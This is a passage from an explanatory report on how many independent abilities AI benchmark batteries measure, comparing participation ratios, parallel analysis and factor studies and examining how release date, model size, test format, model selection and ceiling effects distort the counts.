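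Clustering groups the benchmarks, starting with the most highly correlated. The number of clusters depends on where the analyst stops merging. It doesn't reflect correlations between the final clusters, so two that correlate at 0.7 still count as two. Sha and Zhao found seven clusters among the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models use software functions correctly. One cluster contained simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. But when they analysed the individual tasks, the participation ratio was only 1.5.

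Their comparison of three methods on the individual tasks of four benchmarks shows how far apart the answers can be:

| Benchmark | Participation ratio | Parallel analysis | Eigenvalues above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods count different things. Parallel analysis counts a component that barely passes its threshold the same as one with most of the variance, so its count can exceed the participation ratio, as it does for BFCL. The participation ratio weights every component by its size without removing noise, so many small noisy components can push it far above the number of real factors.

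The rules based on eigenvalues also miss any benchmark that is unrelated to all the others, which matters for formative indices. Such a benchmark has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, however many models take it, so it can never clearly exceed a threshold of 1 or higher. These rules look for factors, and a factor needs at least two benchmarks that share something. In the toy table, adding abstention to the other three columns raises the participation ratio from 1.1 to 1.8, while parallel analysis would not count abstention. The participation ratio is therefore more useful than parallel analysis for finding out whether an index has a term that nothing else could replace.

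### What distorts the count

Pass/fail data inflate the participation ratio. Suppose eight of ten models pass an easy task and only two, both among those eight, pass a hard one. The results fit a single ability perfectly, yet the correlation between the tasks is only 0.25, because six models passed one and failed the other. Tasks that differ only in difficulty can therefore appear to test different abilities. A tetrachoric correlation corrects for this by estimating how strongly the underlying abilities correlate, assuming they are continuous and normally distributed. In Sha and Zhao's data, it cuts the count roughly in half. They also tested the participation ratio on artificial data with between one and 20 known abilities. It overestimated the number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, most when there were few abilities, but ranked the datasets by number of abilities almost perfectly.

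An index whose terms are percentage scores mostly avoids this problem. Sha and Zhao compare the two kinds of terms using the six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The number of independent terms is 1.7 with the original scores and 3.0 if every score above 40% becomes a pass and every other score a fail.

Averaging tasks into categories causes a different distortion, which can lower or raise the number of independent terms. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, has a participation ratio of 6.8 when computed by individual question but 1.1 when computed by its 14 subjects. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of single questions, whether noise or real, and leaves what the subjects have in common. On BFCL, however, the second component accounts for 26% of the variance by category and only 5% by task. One likely reason is that a category with a few unusual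 tasks gets as much weight as a category with hundreds of ordinary ones.

The count also depends on which averages the analyst subtracts from the scores first. Sha and Zhao subtract each task's average, which removes differences in difficulty, and get 28.9 for BigCodeBench. Subtracting each model's average instead gives 4.4, and subtracting both gives 62.3. Subtracting the models' averages removes most of the differences in their general ability, so a high count after that step is little evidence of how many independent terms the original scores contain.

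Finally, even completely unrelated tasks don't reach the maximum count. With a limited number of models, some tasks will correlate by luck. If there are $N$ models, the squared correlation between two unrelated tasks is about $1/N$ on average. Putting this into the formula for $T$ tasks gives approximately

$$\text{PR}_{\text{random}} = \frac{TN}{T+N}$$

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would have a participation ratio of about 10.7 when tested on 96 models, but only 5.5 on ten. Sha and Zhao used this formula as a baseline and found that it came within 10% of the results from shuffled data on all 22 benchmarks they examined. A ratio far below the baseline shows that the tasks overlap a lot, while a ratio close to it may mean either that the tasks are diverse or that the results are mostly noise.

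### Three counts for BigCodeBench

BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical programming tasks, and Sha and Zhao used pass/fail results from 153 models. Its participation ratio of 29 was among the highest they found, although its makers describe it as testing one thing, practical coding. The random baseline for a table of this size is 135, so results on the tasks are much more correlated than chance would produce. Correcting for pass/fail data lowers the participation ratio from 29 to about 16.

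Sha and Zhao then checked how many components differ from chance. They shuffled the results 100 times to destroy any relation between tasks, then compared the real components with the shuffled ones. Eight real components were larger than their shuffled counterparts. The first was 12 times as large, but the eighth was only 3% larger. Parallel analysis gave nine components, as the table above shows.

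Sha and Zhao also tested whether the same components would appear in other models. They split the models at random into two halves, found the components in each half, and measured how well the two sets matched, repeating this 50 times. The average correlation was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 from the third onwards. They conclude that two or three dimensions are reliably reproducible, and that three are enough to rank the models almost exactly as the full benchmark does.

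The first component, general programming ability, accounts for 16.5% of the variance. The second accounts for 3.8% and separates models specialised in code from general-purpose ones. The third accounts for 2.2% and separates models trained to follow instructions from those that were not.

The same benchmark has 29, eight or nine, or two or three dimensions, depending on the method. The figure of 29 is a poor estimate of how many skills BigCodeBench tests because it includes noise and differences in difficulty. Two or three may be too low, because each half had only about 76 models, and small components of similar size can change order or blend together from one half to the other even when the skills behind them are real. Eight or nine is a fair estimate of the number of patterns in these 153 models, and two or three is the number one could expect to find again in a different set of models.

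### How many models it takes

The participation ratio depends on how many models are included. BigCodeBench's is 29 with all 153 models and 7 with only ten. Ten models can differ from each other in at most nine independent ways, however many tasks there are. Sha and Zhao fitted a curve to the ratio as they added models and estimated that it would level off at about 35, reaching half of that with 35 models. SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, gets halfway to its limit of 8.4 with only seven models. For MMLU-Pro, the ratio is 6.8 in a table with 47 models and 20.8 in another with 118, though the second table also has different models in it.

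A battery of a dozen benchmarks is less sensitive, because it has fewer dimensions to find, but small factors can still go unnoticed. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, uses a result from random matrix theory to mark the level that noise can reach. For $k$ unrelated benchmarks and $n$ models, chance alone produces eigenvalues up to about

$$\left(1+\sqrt{k/n}\right)^2$$

For twelve benchmarks, the line is at 3.1 with 20 models, 1.8 with 96, and 1.4 with 400. (The simulated line in *One Capability or Many?*, 1.79, is close to the formula's value for 96 models.) Suppose two of the twelve benchmarks share a skill and correlate at 0.6, and all the other correlations are zero. Their shared component has a true eigenvalue of 1.6. It would be undetectable with 20 models, close to the line with 96, and clearly detectable with 400. So if an analysis of 20 models finds a single factor, there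 may still be a second one too small to detect.

The participation ratio has no such cutoff, but a small sample lowers it too. Del Giudice explains that small samples tend to make large eigenvalues too large and small ones too small, so the variance looks more concentrated than it is. The bias is worst when the true correlations are weak, so it affects diverse batteries more than redundant ones. Some statistical corrections pull the eigenvalues back towards each other.

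Measurement error weakens correlations, which makes benchmarks look more independent than they are. If each benchmark's reliability (the share of its variance that is not error) is known, dividing the correlation between two benchmarks by the square root of the product of their reliabilities removes this effect. For two benchmarks that correlate at 0.79 and each have a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.88. Raising the correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 lowers the ceiling on the participation ratio from 1.6 to 1.3.

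## How many separate things do today's benchmarks measure?

Studies of two leaderboards found that a set of six to twelve text-based benchmarks typically measures the equivalent of one and a half to two unrelated things. Researchers agree less about what the benchmarks measure beyond a general factor. Some find little but noise, some find a second dimension that separates agentic tasks (jobs that a model carries out over many steps, using tools) from hard mathematics, and one team names eight skills.

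### One large general factor

Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* provides the most detailed evidence on a recent set of benchmarks. Every pair of its twelve benchmarks correlated positively across the 96 configurations with complete scores, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. A few of those configurations were the same model at different effort settings, which might have inflated the correlations. But when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

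Zhu does not report a participation ratio, but the published eigenvalues are enough to calculate one. The twelve eigenvalues add up to 12. The first is 9.53, so the other eleven share 2.47. The participation ratio is highest if they share it equally:

$$\frac{12^2}{9.53^2 + 2.47^2/11} = \frac{144}{91.4} = 1.58$$

It is lowest if one of them has all of it:

$$\frac{12^2}{9.53^2 + 2.47^2} = \frac{144}{96.9} = 1.49$$

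The second eigenvalue, 0.91, narrows the range to between 1.55 and 1.57, so the twelve benchmarks have about the same spread of variance as 1.6 unrelated ones. The range is slightly above the 1.53 that a uniform correlation of 0.79 would give, because 0.79 is an average of rank correlations. The eigenvalues come from ordinary correlations, which average at most 0.78 if the first eigenvalue is 9.53.

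*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed ten benchmarks from the same leaderboard. Here too, parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. The first principal component must explain at least as much, so the participation ratio is at most about 1.8. Both studies used scores from Artificial Analysis, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

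The Open LLM Leaderboard is a more independent check because it covers different benchmarks and many more models. Sha and Zhao's participation ratio of 1.7 for its six scores comes from 4,576 models, and the first component accounts for 76% of the variance. In seven subgroups of the models, the ratio ranged from 1.5 to 2.2. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard's average counted nearly the same information twice. But IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, had a correlation of only 0.32 with MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories.

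Benchmarks on different subjects correlate almost as strongly as benchmarks on the same subject. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 within these categories and 0.68 between them. (Its description of the method swaps the two figures, but they are close either way.) If every pair had these values, even a very large set of benchmarks divided equally among the four categories would have a participation ratio of only about 2.0. The individual correlations are rough, since some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

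Other researchers have fitted a single dimension to much larger collections. Ho and colleagues' one-dimensional equation accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a study of how quickly models lose market share, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) built a capability scale by fitting one factor to 733 model versions and 40 tests that Artificial Analysis had run between 2024 and October 2026, counting a substantially revised test as a new one. The correlation between actual and fitted scores had a median of 0.88 across the tests and a minimum of 0.70.

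The factor's correlation with a typical test is 0.88, which means it accounts for 77% of the variance on that test. On the worst-fitting test the correlation is 0.70, so the factor accounts for only about half. Both teams assumed a single dimension, so their results show how well one number works but can't show how many dimensions there are. One number works well enough that Zhang and colleagues' scale ranked models in almost the same order as the Artificial Analysis index, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 across versions of the index.

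### What one dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) looks for a second dimension in the data behind the ECI. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component explains about half the variance, and its main weights are all positive and similar in size, so it looks like general capability. In a parallel analysis, the second component is borderline significant and the rest look like noise.

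Seven benchmarks supply more than 80% of the second component, measured by their squared weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Does office jobs in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates desktop software | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
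| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts where a ball in a picture will roll | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected for its general level. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Ordinary coding benchmarks are not among the seven, so the component has more to do with operating software over many steps than with writing code.

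The component might reflect the practices of two companies more than a general division between skills. Successive models from one company share data and training methods, so five versions of Claude are weaker evidence than five models from unrelated developers. The data also had many gaps, which Epoch AI filled with estimates from the five most similar models. This can make scores look more orderly than they are.

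Ho and colleagues found a related pattern, in which Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse than predicted on images. Google's models deviated in the opposite direction, with Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini models doing better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. It supports the idea of a second dimension but doesn't independently confirm it, because both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

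Zhu's data come from a different source and show a partly similar division. After date adjustment (removing the part of each score that the model's release date predicts), Zhu extracted three factors, although parallel analysis supported only one. These are the loadings:

| Benchmark | Factor 1: agentic work | Factor 2: academic knowledge | Factor 3: physics and hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
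| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| IFBench | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| SciCode | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| AA-LCR | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| CritPt | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
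| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The factors correlate with each other, so these loadings are weights rather than plain correlations, and a value can slightly exceed 1.

Zhu's analysis, like Epoch AI's, separates agentic tasks from very hard technical problems. Because the two analyses used different benchmarks, together they are better evidence for this division than either would be alone. But Zhu's factors mix different kinds of benchmarks. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, loads on the agentic factor, while IFBench, a test of following instructions, loads on the academic one. The third factor depends almost entirely on CritPt, so it is hard to tell whether it reflects a broader ability or only that benchmark's peculiarities. Most models scored near zero on CritPt, so a few strong models may have had a large influence on this factor.

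The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for τ²-Bench's loading on the first factor runs from 0.10 to 0.78, and for GDPval's from 0.44 to 0.99. The third factor has a correlation of 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second, so even if all three are real, they are far from independent.

### One dimension need not mean one ability

A large general factor does not settle whether models have a single underlying ability. Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, performance on tasks that look unrelated depends on one ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, each skill takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. The scores would look much the same in both cases. Zhu similarly argues that strong positive correlations are as consistent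 with several abilities that improve together over time as with one ability.

Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. A better test would be to check whether scores on a task that no developer had trained for follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell which tasks those are.

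The difference matters to anyone who uses an index to judge skills it does not test. In the deep case, a high score is good evidence about those skills, but in the contingent case it is good evidence only if developers have worked on them too.

### Why the answers run from one to eight

Maimon and colleagues have the highest factor count, and they name their eight factors as follows:

- general language understanding
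- fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- understanding long documents
- following instructions and writing truthfully
- answering questions in specialised fields
- social and ethical judgment
- precision and faithfulness to a source
- graduate-level reasoning

Their rules for choosing the number of factors cannot explain the whole gap, because on Zhu's twelve benchmarks the Kaiser rule gives one factor and requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance gives two. Much of the gap must come from the tasks, the models or how the factors are constructed.

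Maimon and colleagues included many older language exercises, such as classifying film reviews, summarising news articles and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Similar tasks did not always share a factor. MNLI and QNLI both test entailment, but MNLI belongs with general language understanding, while QNLI is in a separate factor with bias tests. Some dissimilar tasks did share a factor, such as a paraphrase test based on news and an entailment test based on legal contracts.

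The models are also more varied. They come from 24 families, and the open ones have between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some have uneven abilities. Flan-T5-XL, for example, does well on everyday language tasks but poorly on specialised questions and graduate-level reasoning. Including such models makes more differences in ability available to the analysis than using only general-purpose models would.

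Maimon and colleagues also treat their eight skills as uncorrelated, whereas Zhu lets factors correlate. Zhu warns that requiring uncorrelated factors spreads a strong general factor over several of them. The eight skills and Zhu's single factor may therefore describe partly the same structure. If the eight skills rise and fall together, only a method that allows correlation can show one general ability above them.

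Some of the eight factors are better supported than others. GPQA has a loading of 0.68 on graduate-level reasoning, but no task loads higher than 0.38 on social and ethical judgment, so that factor accounts for at most about 14% of the variance on any task. The set of factors is stable, however. When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, every factor reappeared with little change, and removing single tasks changed the factors even less. When they fitted only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. These results are good evidence that the pattern is real for models and tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence that a battery of current benchmarks would also have eight dimensions.

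The level at which researchers measure scores makes a further difference. Sha and Zhao calculated the participation ratio for 22 sets of scores, mostly at the level of single tasks or subtasks. These are some of the results:

| Scores analysed | Columns | Models | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, instruction version | 1,140 | 126 | 33.0 |
| LiveBench | 494 | 195 | 5.9 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, by subtask | 43 | 188 | 4.5 |
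| Open LLM Leaderboard, by benchmark | 6 | 4,576 | 1.7 |
| MATH, by subject | 7 | 188 | 1.3 |
| GAIA, by difficulty level | 3 | 3,098 | 1.2 |

The result can depend heavily on whether the data are subtask scores or benchmark averages. The Open LLM Leaderboard gives 4.5 for 43 subtasks and 1.7 for six benchmark averages, although the two rows also cover different models. Table size also explains part of the range, because GAIA's three columns could never give more than 3. Sha and Zhao checked the effect of table size by cutting six of the benchmarks to 300 tasks and 50 models each. The figure for BigCodeBench's standard version fell from 28.9 to 19.7, but the order of the six did not change.

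The lower figures are the relevant ones for an index, because each benchmark enters it as one average. BigCodeBench's tasks may differ from each other in many ways, but once their scores are averaged, those differences can no longer affect how the index separates models.

Older studies had already produced different counts for similar reasons. As Zhu recounts, *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors in 29 models and 27 tasks, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In a table of that size, unrelated tasks would produce eigenvalues of up to about 3.9 by chance, so any small factor is uncertain. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a general factor in 591 models and twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, which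 limits the participation ratio to about 1.75.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) uses a few principal components of benchmark scores to predict how models will do on other tasks, including agentic ones. A component can be useful for prediction even if it is too small to pass a test such as parallel analysis, so the best number of components for prediction may be higher than the number of clearly established factors.

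Here are the main results side by side, newest first:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 733 | 40 | One factor assumed; median correlation with actual scores 0.88 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 | 12 | One factor; participation ratio about 1.6 |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | Participation ratio 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | One dimension assumed; misfits in coding and vision |
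| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Those from 2023 onwards | One clear component and one borderline |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |

Every study that counts dimensions finds far fewer than there are benchmarks. Even eight factors are fewer than a fifth of Maimon and colleagues' 44 tasks. In the studies that report the figure for whole-benchmark scores, the first dimension explains between half and four-fifths of the variance. The disagreement is about whether the smaller dimensions are large and stable enough to count, and a buyer comparing current models could reasonably answer that differently from a researcher studying many kinds of language task.

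### The current Artificial Analysis index

Nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. Zhang and colleagues' data run to October 2026, the month version 5 launched, but may include few or none of its new tests. A one-factor fit also would not show how many factors version 5 has.

Zhu's result does not transfer directly to the current index, because none of the twelve benchmarks Zhu analysed is still there in the same form. Four have successors in the index: Terminal-Bench 4.0, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 and HLE-Diamond. By Artificial Analysis's published weights, these four successors make up 45% of the index. The other 55% comes from tests that Zhu did not analyse in any version.

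The loadings give some reason to expect that the current index measures a narrower range of abilities. By October, Artificial Analysis had removed the four benchmarks that loaded most heavily on the academic factor (GPQA Diamond, IFBench, AA-LCR and SciCode). Five agentic tests now have 60% of the weight (AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science). If these load on a single factor, as the agentic tests in Zhu's data did, most of the index will depend on that factor.

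The opposite is also plausible, because the new tests are harder and leave more room for the best models to differ. At launch, six different models each led at least one of the nine evaluations. Some of those differences could be noise, since the leading models' scores are often close and several of the tests are small.

A reliable answer will need many models with complete scores. With version 5's ten terms and 30 models, chance alone could produce an eigenvalue of about 2.5, so a second factor would have to account for a quarter of the total variance to be distinguishable from chance. With 100 models, the threshold would drop to about 1.7, but a skill that only two of the tests share could still fall below it.

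## Does the overlap come from the benchmarks or from the models compared?

Researchers usually have to combine small and large models released over a year or more to find a hundred with complete scores. This mix can make two benchmarks correlate strongly even if they test unrelated skills, because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. When researchers remove the effect of size or release date, the correlations fall, but much of the overlap remains.

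### How progress makes unrelated skills correlate

Suppose four models come out every year. Compared with the others released that year, one is weak at both maths and coding, one is strong at both, one is strong only at maths, and one is strong only at coding. All scores rise by 20 points each year. The table gives each model's maths score, then its coding score.

| Year | Weak at both | Strong at coding | Strong at maths | Strong at both |
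|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2025 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2026 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

The correlation between maths and coding is zero within any one year but 0.73 across all twelve models. Each skill has a variance of 100 within a year, and differences between years add 267. The two skills share only the variance between years, so their correlation across all the models is 267/367. The participation ratio is 2 in any single year and 1.3 for all twelve models. If the pattern lasted five years, the same benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.89 and a participation ratio of 1.1.

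Date adjustment reverses this. Subtracting the 20 points a year that the release date predicts brings the correlation back to zero.

Real benchmark scores also rise steeply over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that release date accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that size and release date were the two strongest correlates of benchmark performance. One reason is that developers kept adding training text, which can help with many subjects at once. The amount grew from about 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first LLaMA model to about 15 trillion for the latest models in that study.

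However, a lower correlation after adjustment doesn't prove that the skills are separate. Suppose two benchmarks measure the same ability, each with a random error variance of 100. If the ability has a variance of 400 across all models, the benchmarks correlate at 400/500, or 0.8. If it has a variance of only 100 among one year's models, they correlate at 100/200, or 0.5. The benchmarks still measure the same ability, but error now makes up half of the variance in scores.

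### Removing the effect of size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) is the largest study of model size. It covers 19 subtasks of BBH and 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters.

For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its size, with a floor at the score expected from guessing. Size accounted for 52% of the variance in scores on Ruin names, a test of humour, but only 12% on Web of lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. After Kearns subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated.

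If every pair of the 19 subtasks had the average correlation, adjusting for model size would raise their participation ratio from 2.3 to 3.7. Parallel analysis supported five factors before the adjustment and six after, though the sixth barely passed. The first eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explains a substantial part of the overlap, but far from all of it. The adjustment may miss part of the shared cause, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

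Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. The argument rests on a comparison of factor models, some of which include size and some of which first convert the scores so that the S-shaped curves become straight lines. Kearns gives the factor shares for three of the four combinations:

| Scores | Size included? | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
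|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Converted | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Converting the scores produces the fall from 72% to 41% even when size is left out, so the fall can't be attributed to size. Including size improves the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalise extra parameters, but worsens the four other measures of fit that Kearns reports. The three large factors in the last row still correlate with size. Size helps to explain the scores, but this comparison does not show that the general factor disappears once size is accounted for.

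### Removing the effect of release date

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so studies of those models adjust for release date instead. In *One Capability or Many?*, adjusting for a straight-line trend over time lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The share fell but did not collapse, so a shared trend seems to explain only part of the general factor.

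The estimated drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Zhu set a threshold of 15 points before the analysis and reports that the result missed it. The threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results, in which correcting for size alone lowered the share from 72% to 41%.

The drop also depends on what counts as a model. With one row per base model instead of one per effort setting, the share drops by 24.1 points, from 90.2% to 66.1%. Among the 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the drop was 16.5 points after adjusting for date alone and 9.3 after adjusting for both date and compute. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap as predictors because later models are also larger. That would explain why adding compute made little difference, but not why the drop became smaller. With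 58 models, the smaller drop could be due to chance.

Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the participation ratio rose from 1.23 to 1.61. All ten correlations stayed positive, ranging from 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond to 0.90 between GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval.

Another approach is to compare only models released close together. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer concludes that laboratories had begun to specialise. But the earlier group included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, and GPT-4, which was more than halfway from the weakest to the strongest on Krakauer's scale. By the later period, average scores had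 risen from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ in general ability. The samples are also so small that the first component of even five unrelated benchmarks would explain 58% or more of the variance about one time in twenty.

The 92% is still informative because those seven models came out within about a year, yet their scores overlapped as much as those of the full set. A trend over several years therefore cannot be the only cause of the overlap.

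### What the benchmarks contribute

Some of the overlap comes from the benchmarks' question formats and grading methods. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. The rankings from knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were about as similar to each other as rankings from benchmarks of the same kind.

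Desai and colleagues then compared the effects of subject and format, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests). The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a fixed answer, and free answers that an AI model grades. Sharing a format (regression coefficient 0.275) predicted similar rankings more strongly than sharing a subject (0.138). For example, one multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that use AI graders.

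The main findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, so they do not depend on combining the two generations. Model size could still affect them, because the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Benchmark designers can reduce the effect of format, unlike a date trend, by using more than one format for each skill.

### A correlation that changes sign

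The choice of models can turn a positive correlation into a negative one. Sha and Zhao compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with those on MuSR. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the rank correlation was about +0.5. In a selected group of 188, it was −0.64, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.54. All 15 pairs of benchmarks on the leaderboard had positive correlations in the full set, but six had clearly negative correlations in the small group.

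The different mix of model sizes probably isn't the main cause of the reversal, although Sha and Zhao say it is. When they control for size, the correlation is still −0.63 in the small group and +0.32 among the 3,502 models on the full leaderboard whose sizes are known. Because the signs are still opposite, something else about how the models were selected must matter. Sha and Zhao suggest that differences in how developers trained the models also contributed.

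Selection alone can create a negative correlation. In the invented table, keeping only the two specialists from a given year changes the correlation from 0 to −1. Selection may have had a similar effect on the 188 models, which over-represent well-known ones, but there is no direct evidence of this. According to Sha and Zhao, the 188 are all the models with publicly available subtask scores. However, Kearns collected subtask scores for 4,395 models on one of the same six benchmarks, so it is unclear why these 188 were the ones available.

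Sha and Zhao advise people choosing among models of similar size to expect those with higher MATH scores to have lower MuSR scores. That advice relies on the small group. The correlation between MATH and MuSR was positive in all seven subgroups of the full leaderboard that they checked, including groups of similarly sized models. BBH and MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.96 in both the full leaderboard and the small group, and at least 0.88 in every subgroup. This consistency is much stronger evidence of a real relationship between two benchmarks.

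### Weak models, strong models and ceilings

The number of independent terms also changes with the strength of the models. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models by average score and calculated the participation ratio in overlapping groups of 500. The ratio was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

The decline became more consistent when Sha and Zhao gave every benchmark the same variance within each group, so it was not caused by strong models' scores bunching together near the top of some benchmarks. The recovery was larger than chance would explain. In repeated samples of 300 models, the ratio averaged 1.60 in the fairly strong group and 2.68 in the strongest. They suggest that the best models differed more because some developers concentrated on reasoning, others on following instructions and others on knowledge. The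 leaderboard closed in March 2025 and included only open models, so the same pattern may not hold among today's leading models.

Ceiling effects mattered more on SWE-bench Verified. As the average share of bugs that agents fixed rose from 25% to 66%, the participation ratio for its 500 tasks fell by 28%. The calculation doesn't rescale the pass/fail results to give every task the same variance. A task that half the agents pass has a variance of 0.25, but one that 95% pass has a variance of less than 0.05 and hardly affects the ratio. The ratio can therefore fall simply because agents have mastered many of the tasks.

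Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis with only the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%. The ratio then varied between 13.6 and 18.2 without a trend, so the ceiling effect explains at least part of the original decline. It may not explain all of it, because the 70 tasks are only 14% of the benchmark and may not be typical of the rest.

When an index standardises benchmark scores, a ceiling can instead raise the participation ratio. Standardising gives the small, noisy differences left on a saturated benchmark as much variance as any other benchmark's scores.

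### Which models to use

Researchers disagree about whether the shared trend is a distortion or what an index should measure. Kearns argues that if we ignore model size, we mistake it for a capability. If a factor mostly tracks the number of parameters, we learn little from it that we could not learn from a model's specifications. But larger and newer models really can do more, and their abilities are real whatever caused them. Zhu makes this point about adjusting for date, which removes real improvement along with any other effect of date.

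Height and vocabulary, for comparison, both increase as children grow up, so they correlate strongly across a whole school but hardly at all within one class. Both results are correct. The correlation across the school is useful for judging roughly how old a child is, but the weak correlation within a class means a teacher shouldn't assume that the tallest pupil knows the most words.

An index that tracks progress over years should therefore use models from the whole period, without adjusting for date. Such an index is meant to measure the trend, and strong correlations between benchmarks are good evidence that one number can describe it. But the skills behind that number may be unrelated, as in the invented table.

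A buyer choosing between current models needs the correlations between benchmarks across models released at about the same time, with one row per base model. If the buyer can only use models of a certain size, the comparison should have the same limit. Few such models will have complete scores, so the practical substitute is often to use a larger set and adjust for release date. In Krakauer's data, this adjustment raised the participation ratio by about a third, but only to 1.61 for five benchmarks. The buyer should expect more independent differences than the unadjusted figure implies, but far fewer than the number of benchmarks.

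## How many independent terms are enough?

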